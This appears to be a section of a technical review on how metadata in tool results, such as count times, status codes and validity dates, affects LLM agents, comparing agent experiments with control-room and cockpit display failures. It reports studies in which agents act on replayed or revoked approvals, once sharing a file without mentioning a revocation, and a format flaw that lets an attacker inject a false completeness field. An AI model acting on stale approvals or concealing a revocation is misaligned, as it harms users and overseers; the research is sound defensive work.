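Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, asked 15 models questions about JSON responses from services such as hotel booking and product search. When the researchers added records to lengthen the responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, the reported drops in accuracy ranged from 7% for GPT-4o to 91% for Mistral-large. The models did better when the record with the answer was near the end. This is a reason not to put completeness fields first, but a harness that cuts off the end of a result would remove fields placed there.

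Metadata makes a response longer and gives the model more data to confuse with the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They placed irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about it. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. When they replaced the irrelevant text with 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths problems and Claude 3.5 lost 6.0, while a Gemini model gained 6.2. Length alone can therefore reduce accuracy, although it doesn't always.

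Recalling facts seems to be easier than reasoning with them. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after 200 turns of conversation, a DeepSeek model still remembered all 12 facts it had been given. An agent might likewise repeat the time of a stock count when asked, but fail to use it in a decision.

None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The experiments on length also add thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The metadata on 50 records is small in comparison, though ten such results in one task would add 24,000 tokens.

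Extra text can also improve accuracy enough to justify the added tokens. Kate and colleagues added a schema that described the structure of each response. The schema improved accuracy for all 15 models when they wrote code to extract the answer, and for 7 of the 15 when they answered directly.

### Experiments with labels and formats

Few experiments vary a tool result's metadata while keeping its data the same. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models web search results that contained a wrong answer, with or without a label for the source or its reliability. Without labels, the models repeated the wrong answer 75.4% of the time. With labels, the rate was between 73.8% and 75.8%, and no overall difference was statistically significant. When the prompt told the models to consider the labels, a "low" reliability label reduced the rate by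 4.0 percentage points. Without that instruction, the labels added tokens without measurable benefit. The researchers labelled only corrupted results, so they did not measure whether labels distract a model from correct ones.

The effect of a field in a tool description depends on the domain as well as the model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, only 6 of 17 types of information affected GPT-4o's success in the same direction in all three domains tested.

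A tool can also keep every field and write it more compactly. JSON repeats the field names in every record. TOON, a recent alternative, writes them once above a table:

```
rows[3]{part,site,available}:
  M8-0417,Leeds,3
  M8-0533,Leeds,9
  M8-0821,Bristol,4
```

TRON, another compact format, defines a type of record once and then lists the values for each record. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) compared both formats with JSON on four agent benchmarks, using five configurations of open models. In the results below, the models read tool descriptions and results in a compact format but wrote their calls in JSON. Each range spans the five configurations' averages across the benchmarks.

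| | TOON | TRON |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 2% to 18% fewer | 0% to 27% fewer |
| Accuracy | Up to 9 points lower | From 3 points higher to 14 points lower |

The effect depended heavily on the task. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on one set of function calls, but on another benchmark its accuracy rose by 13 points and it used 29% fewer tokens. When the models also had to write their calls in the compact format, malformed calls led to extra steps, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON. A tool that uses TOON only for its results avoids these malformed calls.

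Kutschka and Geiger compressed descriptions and results together, so the effect of compact results alone is unknown. They tested no frontier models, but they cite an experiment by McMillan with 11 models, including frontier ones, in which the format had no significant overall effect on accuracy in writing database queries. They also cite a security problem with TOON, in which an attacker can write text inside a value so that a program reads it as a separate field. An attacker could use this to add a false `complete: true` to a result.

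When every record has the same metadata, putting it in a shared header saves far more tokens than switching to a new format. The header removes 2,340 of the 2,400 tokens, or 97.5%, and the result is still ordinary JSON.

### When the agent has to open the report

Saving a long result to a file also keeps it out of the context. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tests this with 158 multiple-choice questions that an agent answers by running PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. The simulator's reports are up to 846,800 characters long. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the tool result, keeping only the first and last 50,000 characters if the report was longer than 100,000. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could choose which sections to open.

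With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no detectable net loss.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find out where the agents lost the right answer. These are the results for questions with numeric answers:

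| | GPT-5.2, pasted | GPT-5.2, contents | GPT-5.1, pasted | GPT-5.1, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| Answered correctly, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

The agents often didn't open the report. GPT-5.2 skipped it in 60% of runs and usually read a second file, which it had told the simulator to write. That file contained the same values with more digits. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, which was one of the other answer options.

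To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued each run once with the pasted report and once with the table of contents. Over three repeats, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

An instruction to round correctly did not help, but one that named the report as the authoritative source and explained why almost eliminated skipped reports. With that instruction, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 98.8% of the cases where it had seen the right value. GPT-5.4, which had also skipped many reports, reached 81.6% accuracy, about eight points higher than with either the pasted report or the plain table of contents. Pasting reports that fit within the limit and using a table of contents only for longer ones also worked.

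With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 used 61,800 input tokens per question, only 6% fewer than the 65,700 it used with the pasted report. The loss of accuracy may be smaller elsewhere, because many of the wrong options differed from the right one only in the last digit. But a stock tool that returns both the shelf count and the number left after reservations gives the agent a similar choice, so a short note on which number to use when promising stock would justify the extra tokens.

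### Ways to spend fewer tokens

Suppose 47 of the 50 parts were counted on Monday evening and the other three a week earlier. The tool's author could report this in several ways. The token figures are estimates that assume the same 12 tokens per field.

| Method | Metadata in the stock list | Tokens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields on every record | All four fields, 50 times | 2,400 | Fewer rows fit |
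| One header | One time and source for the list | 60 | It hides the three old counts |
| Header with exceptions | The header, plus a count time on three rows | 96 | A program that extracts single rows loses the header |
| Exceptions only | A count time on three rows | 36 | Silence is ambiguous |
| Detail on request | An identifier for a second call | 12 | The agent may never ask |
| Kept by the harness | None | 0 | The model can't take it into account |

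A header with exceptions suits this list best:

```json
{
  "unless_stated": {
    "counted_at": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z",
    "source": "shelf scan",
    "age_check": "ran on all 50 rows"
  },
  "rows": [
    {"part": "M8-0417", "available": 3},
    {"part": "M8-0533", "available": 9,
     "counted_at": "2026-09-28T18:00:00Z"}
  ]
}
```

If the tool reported only the exceptions, the agent could not tell whether the other 47 rows had passed the check or whether the check had crashed. Suppose 5% of counts are faulty and a check catches 80% of the faults without false alarms. If the check ran and gave no warning, the chance of a fault is

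$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 1\%$$

If the check did not run, the chance is still 5%, and the agent receives the same row. The `age_check` line removes this ambiguity and uses few tokens. It should name the check, because a row that passed an age check may still have the wrong quantity. Likewise, the monitor in *Outcome Monitors* missed truncated outputs, so a result it did not flag may still be incomplete. Reporting only exceptions does keep warnings rare, which helps people who would otherwise be overloaded with alarms and may help agents too.

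Providing details only on request works for information that an agent can identify as necessary, such as the identifiers in Anthropic's detailed response format, but not for warnings, which the agent has no reason to request. An extra call can also use more tokens than it saves. In a 30,000-token conversation, the model has to reread the whole conversation to process the answer, which uses as many tokens as a 60-token header does in 500 requests.

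The harness can keep fields that only software needs, such as hashes, provenance identifiers and version labels. It can also check the time of the count at runtime and, for example, block any reservation based on a count more than four hours old, whether or not the model has taken the date into account. It should return the reason for the block and suggest a new count, or the agent may try the same reservation again.

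For a single part, these savings aren't worth the trouble. All four fields take about 48 tokens, and leaving out the time of the count would save 12 of them but could lose the supplier an order.

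## Data-quality indicators on human operators' displays

Factory operators and pilots also must act on readings that may be old or wrong, and some of their displays mark doubtful data. Accidents and experiments involving these displays give evidence about what an indicator should report and whether people respond to it.

### Status codes in industrial systems

OPC UA is an open standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and software. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, each value can come with a status code, a source timestamp and a server timestamp. Inductive Automation's *public class DataValue* describes these timestamps for one implementation: the source timestamp is when the value arrived from the underlying data source, and the server timestamp is when the server received it. The two fields therefore separate two possible meanings of "timestamp", though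 in this implementation neither is necessarily the time of the measurement.

The status is good, uncertain or bad. If it indicates an error, the server must replace the value with null. For a temperature reading of 82 degrees, the recipient gets:

| Status | Value | Status field in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 82 | Left out |
| Uncertain | 82 | Present |
| Bad | null | Present |

Returning a null is stricter than the approach in *Outcome Monitors*, where the monitor passes on a suspicious value with a note. The null prevents the agent from acting on a wrong number from the tool, although the agent may still make one up.

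The last column comes from the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue*, which specifies that JSON messages omit the status when a value is good. Programs that follow the standard treat a missing status as good. But if a tool wrapper copies only the value, an agent can't distinguish an uncertain 82 from a good one. A wrapper for agents should therefore always include the status, even when it is "good".

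The recipient must decide what to do with an uncertain value. OPC Labs' *Opc.Ua.Core~Opc.Ua.DataValue members* documents a programming library that has one test that accepts good and uncertain values and another that groups uncertain values with bad ones. A trend graph could use the first test, and a program that opens a valve could use the second. The stock agent could likewise use an uncertain count to describe typical stock levels but not to promise 120 units.

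A system can identify doubtful readings by comparing related measurements. Nuclear Engineering International describes power-plant software that calculates a reconciled value for each measurement and compares the gap between the two with the measurement's uncertainty. A simplified version works like the volume check on the nightly table, but with a 95% limit of 1.96 standard deviations instead of three. Suppose the last stock count, plus deliveries and minus sales, gives 130 units, but a new count gives 142. If the counting error has a standard deviation of 4, the gap is three standard deviations and the new count is suspect. The check doesn't show whether the error is in the count or the sales records.

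### Guidance for control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses NUREG-0700 to review the displays and controls of nuclear plants. The current edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), treats data quality and update rate as part of display design. It has separate sections on frozen displays, valve-position indicators, alarms and degraded instruments. Its criteria are not requirements, so a reviewer can accept a design that departs from them. The NRC drew on existing standards, experiments, plant experience and records of failures to write the guidance on degraded conditions.

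A frozen display is hard to notice because a number that has stopped updating looks the same as a steady reading. The designer can blank the number or keep the last value, marked as old and with the time of the reading. Blanking stops the operator from using an old reading, but the last value can still be useful, for example if it shows that a tank was nearly full ten minutes ago. In either case, the warning should appear where the number is displayed, because a warning on a separate status page is easy to miss, like an error that a tool writes only to a log file.

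### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and they did not heed other signs of a leak. Fearing the system was filling with water, they also cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor core suffered severe damage.

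The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. The Commission also blamed the accident on the operators' deficient training, their confusing procedures, and the lack of clear instructions after a similar incident at another plant.

The design rule is that an indicator should report an observation of the state it describes. If the system knows only that it sent a command, the indicator should say so. A tool that reserves parts can break this rule by returning "reserved" as soon as it puts the request in a queue. A better result would be:

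```json
{
  "reservation": "R-5521",
  "request": "sent at 09:14:05",
  "reserved": "not yet confirmed",
  "next": "call get_reservation"
}
```

The tool should report the parts as reserved only after it has read the reservation back from the stock system.

### The age of a cockpit radar image

Pilots can receive weather images, called mosaics, that combine scans from several ground radar stations. In a safety alert, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012) warned that the cockpit display showed the age of the mosaic. The radar data was always older, because the scans had to reach the service provider and wait for the next mosaic. In extreme cases, the oldest data could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicated, though the NTSB did not consider this typical.

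The alert describes two fatal accidents. In March 2010, a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee. During the flight, the pilot received an image whose displayed age was about one minute, but its weather data was about five minutes old. The image showed severe weather about 7 miles from the helicopter's base at roughly the time the storm was crossing the base. In December 2011, a small plane broke up near Bryan, Texas, killing five people. *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the last three images should each have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

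These accidents show that the label was misleading, but not that the correct age would have saved anyone. Some pilots may also have known about the delay. Air Facts Journal objected that aviation writers had long explained what the age indicator meant. According to Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous*, the manual for the GPS device in the Texas accident said to use the radar images only for long-range planning. The NTSB's narrower complaint was that it had found no guidance detailing how large the gap could be. Even with such guidance, a pilot would have had to remember it while looking at a display that showed "1 min".

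A combined result should give the age of its oldest part. If source $i$ observed its data at time $t_i$, then

$$\text{age} = \text{now} - \min_i t_i$$

Suppose the stock tool adds up counts from Leeds at 09:00, Bristol at 06:00 and Hull at 18:00 the previous day. At 09:14 the total is as old as the Hull count, 15 hours and 14 minutes, even if the tool computed it a second ago. But if the customer wants parts from Leeds, the relevant age is that of the Leeds count, 14 minutes. The tool should therefore keep the time for each site where it can. Similarly, a pilot would benefit from knowing the age of the scan that covers the airport ahead.

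### Experiments with pilots

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known test of a changing confidence display. The study used a neural-network decision aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

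Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the aircraft loses lift. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The experiment measured behaviour as well as trust. It supports designing tools to give a confidence score with each result, instead of only an average accuracy in the tool's description.

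The result is limited because all the participants were experienced pilots using one kind of aid. They could also see whether their response was working, whereas the stock agent may not find out that a count was wrong until after it has made a promise.

In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared a baseline with two kinds of aid, status displays that describe the problem and command displays that show the pilot what to do. Pilots handled icing better with either display when its information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than at baseline, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

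This conflicts somewhat with the evidence on agents. Woo and colleagues found that guidance on what to do often helped models recover from errors, and the notes in *Outcome Monitors* helped when they listed other tools to try. But models may also follow bad advice. A tool could reduce this risk by stating the observed fact first and suggesting an action only when the cause is known. For example, "Hull did not respond" is useful even if the suggestion to call Hull again is wrong.

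Researchers have tried cues that appear only when a person seems to trust a system too much or too little, as an alternative to showing confidence all the time. People who received these cues matched their trust to the system's reliability better than people who received none.

### False alarms, overload and constant warnings

Most warnings can be false even when a check is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of tool results are faulty, and a check flags 90% of the faulty results and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 results, it flags 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The chance that a flagged result is faulty is

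$$\frac{18}{18 + 49} \approx 27\%$$

A person who investigates these warnings will find nothing wrong almost three times out of four, and may stop investigating. If the check flagged only 0.5% of sound results, about 79% of its warnings would be correct. Reducing false alarms can therefore improve the credibility of warnings more than catching the last few faults.

Correct alarms can also be useless if too many arrive at once. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind and jammed at one point. The President's Commission on the accident found that the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. NUREG-0700 now covers how to prioritise, filter and suppress alarms.

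Some warnings were already on before the accident. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The pipe downstream of the relief valve had also been above its permitted temperature for weeks. High temperature there can indicate a leaking valve, but a warning that is always on can't show that something has changed.

Operators can also miss a correct indicator. Two lights showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

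### What carries over to agents

Some of these lessons concern the information in the signal, so they apply to any reader. Others depend on how people see, remember and learn.

| Practice | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|
| Report the observed state instead of the command | Yes. The reader can't recover the missing fact from the indicator |
| Date a combined result by its oldest part | Yes, for the same reason |
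| Remove a value known to be bad | Mostly. The agent can't use it but may invent another |
| Show confidence for each result | Uncertain. The pilots had expertise and feedback |
| Use colour, flashing or sound | No, if the model reads only text |
| Limit the number of warnings | Partly. People and models have different limits |
| Train the reader | Partly. A tool description can explain the fields each time |

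The false-alarm calculation applies to agents too. If only 27% of warnings are correct and an agent rejects every flagged result, most of the results it rejects will be sound. People may also lose trust in an alarm after months of false warnings, but a model's weights do not change between calls, so false alarms from earlier sessions can't affect it unless the developer trains it on them or the harness carries them into its context. Within a long conversation, earlier false alarms remain in the prompt and might make the model discount later warnings.

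Agents can also ignore a constant warning for reasons other than habit. The agents that ignored the fixed warning in *Outcome Monitors* had not had months to get used to it, but they could not use it to tell a faulty result from a sound one.

Overload also works differently for a model. A person can't read 100 alarms in a few seconds, but a model can process them in one prompt, though they use up tokens and perhaps attention. For a model, the closest equivalent to moving an indicator from the back of a control panel to the front is making sure that the harness passes the field on, since a status that stays in `_meta` may be as invisible to the model as the light behind the maintenance tag was to the operator.

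## Experiments on whether agents act on metadata

A metadata field that reaches the model may still not affect the agent's behaviour, or may affect it in the wrong way. Researchers can measure this by changing the metadata on a result and recording what the agent does next. The test also has to separate the agent's reaction to the field's value from its reaction to the field being there at all.

### A test with four conditions

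Suppose a researcher gives the stock agent a count of 142 and records how often it requests a new count before it promises anything. Half of the counts are from yesterday and half are a minute old. In half of each group, the result includes the age. The outcome might be:

| Data | Requests a new count, age hidden | Requests a new count, age shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's count | 10% | 60% | +50 points |
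| Minute-old count | 10% | 55% | +45 points |

A researcher who tested only yesterday's counts would conclude that the age field works very well. But the field caused almost as many new requests when the count was fresh, so the agent is reacting to the field's presence and hardly at all to its value. The effect of the value is the difference between the two changes:

$$(60 - 10) - (55 - 10) = 5 \text{ points}$$

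When the age is hidden, the agent receives the same input in both rows, so any difference in how often it checks is due to chance. The researcher still needs both rows because the same promise can be right when the count is fresh and wrong when it is old.

Such a test also needs many runs. With 100 independent runs per condition, the margin of error on the five points is about ±16 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 1,000 runs per condition, although using the same tasks in every condition can lower that number.

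The researcher should score at least four outcomes:

| Outcome | Measurement in the stock example |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent mentions that the count is old |
| Changed action | It requests a new count, makes the promise conditional or asks a person |
| Correct final state | The promise matches the stock that is really there |
| Needless checks | It requests a new count when the first was a minute old |

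An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it mentions the count's age but still promises 120 units, it has noticed the problem without changing its action. An agent that calls the tool again after every result will catch every old count that a second call can correct, but it will also make many needless checks.

### Age fields on replayed approvals

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested freshness fields on an agent that shares files. The agent has to confirm that a file is approved for sharing before it shares it. During the task, the harness delivers a genuine approval from a different task, for a different file. For example, an agent working on `report-south` receives the approval for `report-north`. If it shares `report-north`, the run counts as an error.

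The researchers added three fields to the approval: its age, a version number for the state of the system, and a label for the period in which the approval was valid. The harness either passed these fields on or removed them. GPT-5.5 attempted the task ten times in each condition.

| Age of the approval | Errors, fields hidden | Errors, fields shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
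| Intermediate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very stale | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The fields made no difference in the first two rows, so their presence alone did not make the agent cautious. If the drop in the last row is real, it came from the fields' values. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the drop could be due to chance. The error rate also varies between runs with similar settings. In the paper's main test of the same task, without freshness fields, GPT-5.5 made 7 errors in 10 trials, and about 26 in 30 when the researchers ran more trials.

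The age field contained the word `high_stale` instead of a number, so the model did not have to judge whether the approval was too old. A value such as "15 h 14 min" might have had less effect.

The test also never gives the agent a valid approval. Even the "fresh" approval was for the wrong file, so the agent should have rejected it in every row. The test therefore can't show whether the fields would cause needless checks on valid approvals. It covers one model, one agent framework (LlamaIndex) and one scenario. Other models may behave very differently, since average error rates in the paper's main test ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

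In a related test, Zhi and colleagues told the model that the earlier approval had been revoked. Errors fell from 10 of 10 to 2 of 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. When the state of the file had changed but nobody had explicitly revoked the approval, the agent still erred in all 10 trials. A notice seems to help more when it gives the consequence of a change, here that the approval is no longer valid. But in one of the two failures, the agent shared the file without mentioning the revocation.

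### Checks outside the model

The researchers also tested three runtime checks at the gateway between the agent and its tools:

- **Call-ID binding** gives each tool call an identifier. The gateway passes a result to the agent only if it belongs to the call that is waiting for an answer.
- **One-shot tickets** allow one action each. Before the agent can share a file, it must present an unused ticket from the current session.
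- **World-state epochs** are version numbers for each file's state. The number goes up when someone shares the file or revokes its approval, and the gateway rejects an action based on an older number.

One experiment tested GPT-5.5 on five combinations of task and fault. The faults included an approval for the wrong object, a revoked approval, an approval the agent had already used, and an approval that arrived after a cancellation. Without a check, 70% to 100% of runs ended in an error, while no runs did with any of the three checks.

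The model did not get better at recognising bad approvals. With tickets or version numbers, it still tried to take the wrong action in 80% to 100% of runs, and the gateway blocked these attempts. Call-ID binding took effect earlier in the process, by keeping the old approval out of the model's context.

A simpler check compared only the file named in the approval with the file in the task. It blocked approvals for the wrong file, but it did not test whether an approval was current, so when the agent received an old approval for the right file, the agent shared that file a second time in every run.

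Call-ID binding would likewise not detect yesterday's count if the stock agent's tool read it from a cache, because the tool returned it in answer to the right call. A version check, like the one in HTTP's `If-Match`, would detect it if the stock system raises the version number with every sale.

In a second phase, after each blocked action, the researchers stopped replaying old results and let the agent try a legitimate action. The gateway refused none of these actions, and all succeeded. However, the researchers excluded trials in which the second phase did not finish, which may make the recovery rate look better than it was. The second phase was also simple, with one fresh approval and one valid action. A system in real use, with many simultaneous changes, could produce more false refusals.

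### Timestamps and the decision to call again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of whether models use elapsed time. Its dataset contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already called a tool and the user asks a follow-up question. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. The 76 scenarios range from baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock-market orders, which can change within seconds.

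Each conversation has three versions with different gaps before the last question. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed.

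They then tested 18 models with and without a timestamp at the start of every message, such as `[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z]`. The main score averages two shares:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{calls when people wanted one} + \text{direct answers when people wanted no call})$$

A model scores 50% if it always calls the tool or if it never does. In the invented stock experiment, showing each count's age would raise the score only from 50% to 52.5%, because needless calls on fresh counts almost cancel out the gain from extra calls on old ones.

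| Help given to the models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No timestamps | Near 50% for most models, just above 55% for the best |
| Timestamp on every message | Higher for OpenAI models and some larger Qwen3 models, but never above 65% |
| Timestamp and elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed" | At most 1 to 4 points higher for a few models |
| Reminder to be aware of elapsed time | Little or no change |
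| Detailed rules with examples | Much higher for o3 and o4-mini, little change for most others |

With timestamps, most models called the tool more often, both when people wanted a call and when they did not. This matches the invented experiment, in which a field makes the agent act more often but not much more selectively.

Giving the models the elapsed time directly hardly helped, so subtracting timestamps was probably not their main difficulty. They may not have considered the time at all. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts written by Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. A model may therefore ignore a result's age even when the tool computes it.

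Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among cases with similar elapsed times. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough sign that earlier results are old. The stock agent might therefore repeat a call after ten quick messages but not after one message that arrived the next day.

Training helped much more than most prompts did. The researchers trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on people's choices, then tested them on scenarios not in the training data. Agreement with people's choices rose sharply for all five, so small models can learn to use timestamps this way.

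The study has the good and bad cases that TRAP lacks, but people's preferences are not the same as correct outcomes. For example, a person may want the agent to check a booking that turns out to be unchanged. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Each test ends with the decision to call, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done with a new result. The timestamps were on the messages, and a timestamp beside the number itself might be harder to overlook.

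### The same text with a different date

Some researchers isolate the effect of a date by changing it while keeping the text the same. These experiments measure how models rank passages or answer questions, so they don't show whether an agent would call a tool again.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank 100 passages for each search query. They then gave every passage an invented publication date and had the models rank them again. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier, back to 1926. Some passages moved far, one of them by 95 places. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries.

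That shift probably overstates the preference for new dates. The top ten began with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into it made the average newer, even if the model had moved it for another reason. Fang and colleagues also compared pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They put a 1980 date on the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date on the other, which reversed up to 25% of preferences on average. Both tests used old models, the strongest being GPT-4o, but the result suggests that a date can change which passages a model chooses even when the query doesn't ask for recent ones.

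A more recent experiment concerns the difference between the time of a fact and the time of its retrieval. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked what was true on a certain date. Each version had a revision date, which shows when someone edited the page, and a collection date, which shows when a program fetched it. In one example, the question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025:

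| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, first condition | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second condition | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both conditions, because fetching an old page later doesn't update its text. But on 595 pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version, rather than the newer one, had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points even with an instruction not to choose by collection date.

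The effect was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so stronger models may largely avoid this mistake. Reasoning reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Swapping collection dates that were far from the date in the question had much less effect.

Even true collection dates could lower accuracy. When the researchers gave both versions their actual fetch date, accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than without the field, a clear difference in three of the five models. Two of the models also did clearly worse when the field contained only the word "unknown". The researchers could not establish that a real date lowered accuracy more than "unknown" did, so much of the loss may come from adding the field and its explanation.

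This is a reason to be careful with `fetched_at` in a stock result. A weaker model might treat yesterday's count as current because the tool fetched it today, even if `counted_at` is on the next line. If the harness already supplies the current time, the tool can log the fetch time and show the model only `counted_at`.

### Stating when a result stops being valid

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) report the experiment closest to the four-condition design. They collected 50 cases in which official guidance or rules changed on a known date. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a current date on which the document was still valid and once with a later date. The model had to judge whether the document applied and choose between the old and new answers.

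The researchers measured how much more often the model gave the old answer while it was right:

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of old answers. A model that always follows the document scores zero, as does one that always ignores it. When the models had only the document's date and the current date, their answers changed little. If the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

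The dates alone were not really enough, because a document's age doesn't show whether someone has since replaced it. The stated end date supplied that fact, and the large models could then compare it with the current date. This fits the revocation notice in TRAP. It also supports adding a field such as "valid until 22:00" beside the time of the count in the stock tool. However, the prompt included a question about whether the document applied. An ordinary tool result doesn't include one, so an agent might use the same field less reliably.

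### Correct answers after unnoticed faults

Scoring only the final answer can miss what an agent did with a faulty result. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) starts with successful runs on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a faulty one, then let the agent continue with working tools. They produced 3,175 such runs with three models and six types of fault.

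The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so only about a third of runs had both a correct answer and an explicit acknowledgement. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or clearly irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

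An agent can reach a correct answer without noticing the fault. For example, a later search may return the same fact, or the model may remember it from training. The stock agent can't rely on either if it makes one call about a number that exists only in the supplier's database. As in Kraishan's study, an agent that doesn't mention the fault may still have noticed it, so an experiment should record actions as well as statements.

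Recovery also varied by model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. In a test on GPT-4.1 alone, a metadata field could have raised the share of correct answers by only a few percentage points, however much it improved noticing.

### Confirming that the treatment took effect

An experiment has to confirm that its change reached the model. The harness may remove a field before the model sees it, and an output cap has no effect on a run in which every output is shorter than the cap. *Harness or Model?* compared two output caps but could not confirm this, because its logs didn't record how long the original outputs were.

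The two groups of runs also took place on different days, with different numbers of parallel runs and repeats. For one of the two models, the results were compatible with anything from a 20% decrease to a 53% increase in cost. The paper recommends logging the original length of every tool output and whether the harness shortened it.

A metadata experiment needs a record of the exact text that the model received. Without one, a researcher could conclude that agents ignore a result's age when the model never saw it. This could happen if the researcher puts the age in `structuredContent` but the client passes only `content` to the model. TRAP recorded whether the replayed approval reached the model. It did in every run of the freshness test, so failed delivery can't explain the results.

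### Fields without a controlled test

None of these experiments varies a result count, a statement of completeness or the outcome of a checksum. *TurnCost* provides only observational evidence on truncation notices. Researchers have, however, tested source labels while keeping the text unchanged, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* varied the guidance for the same kinds of error.

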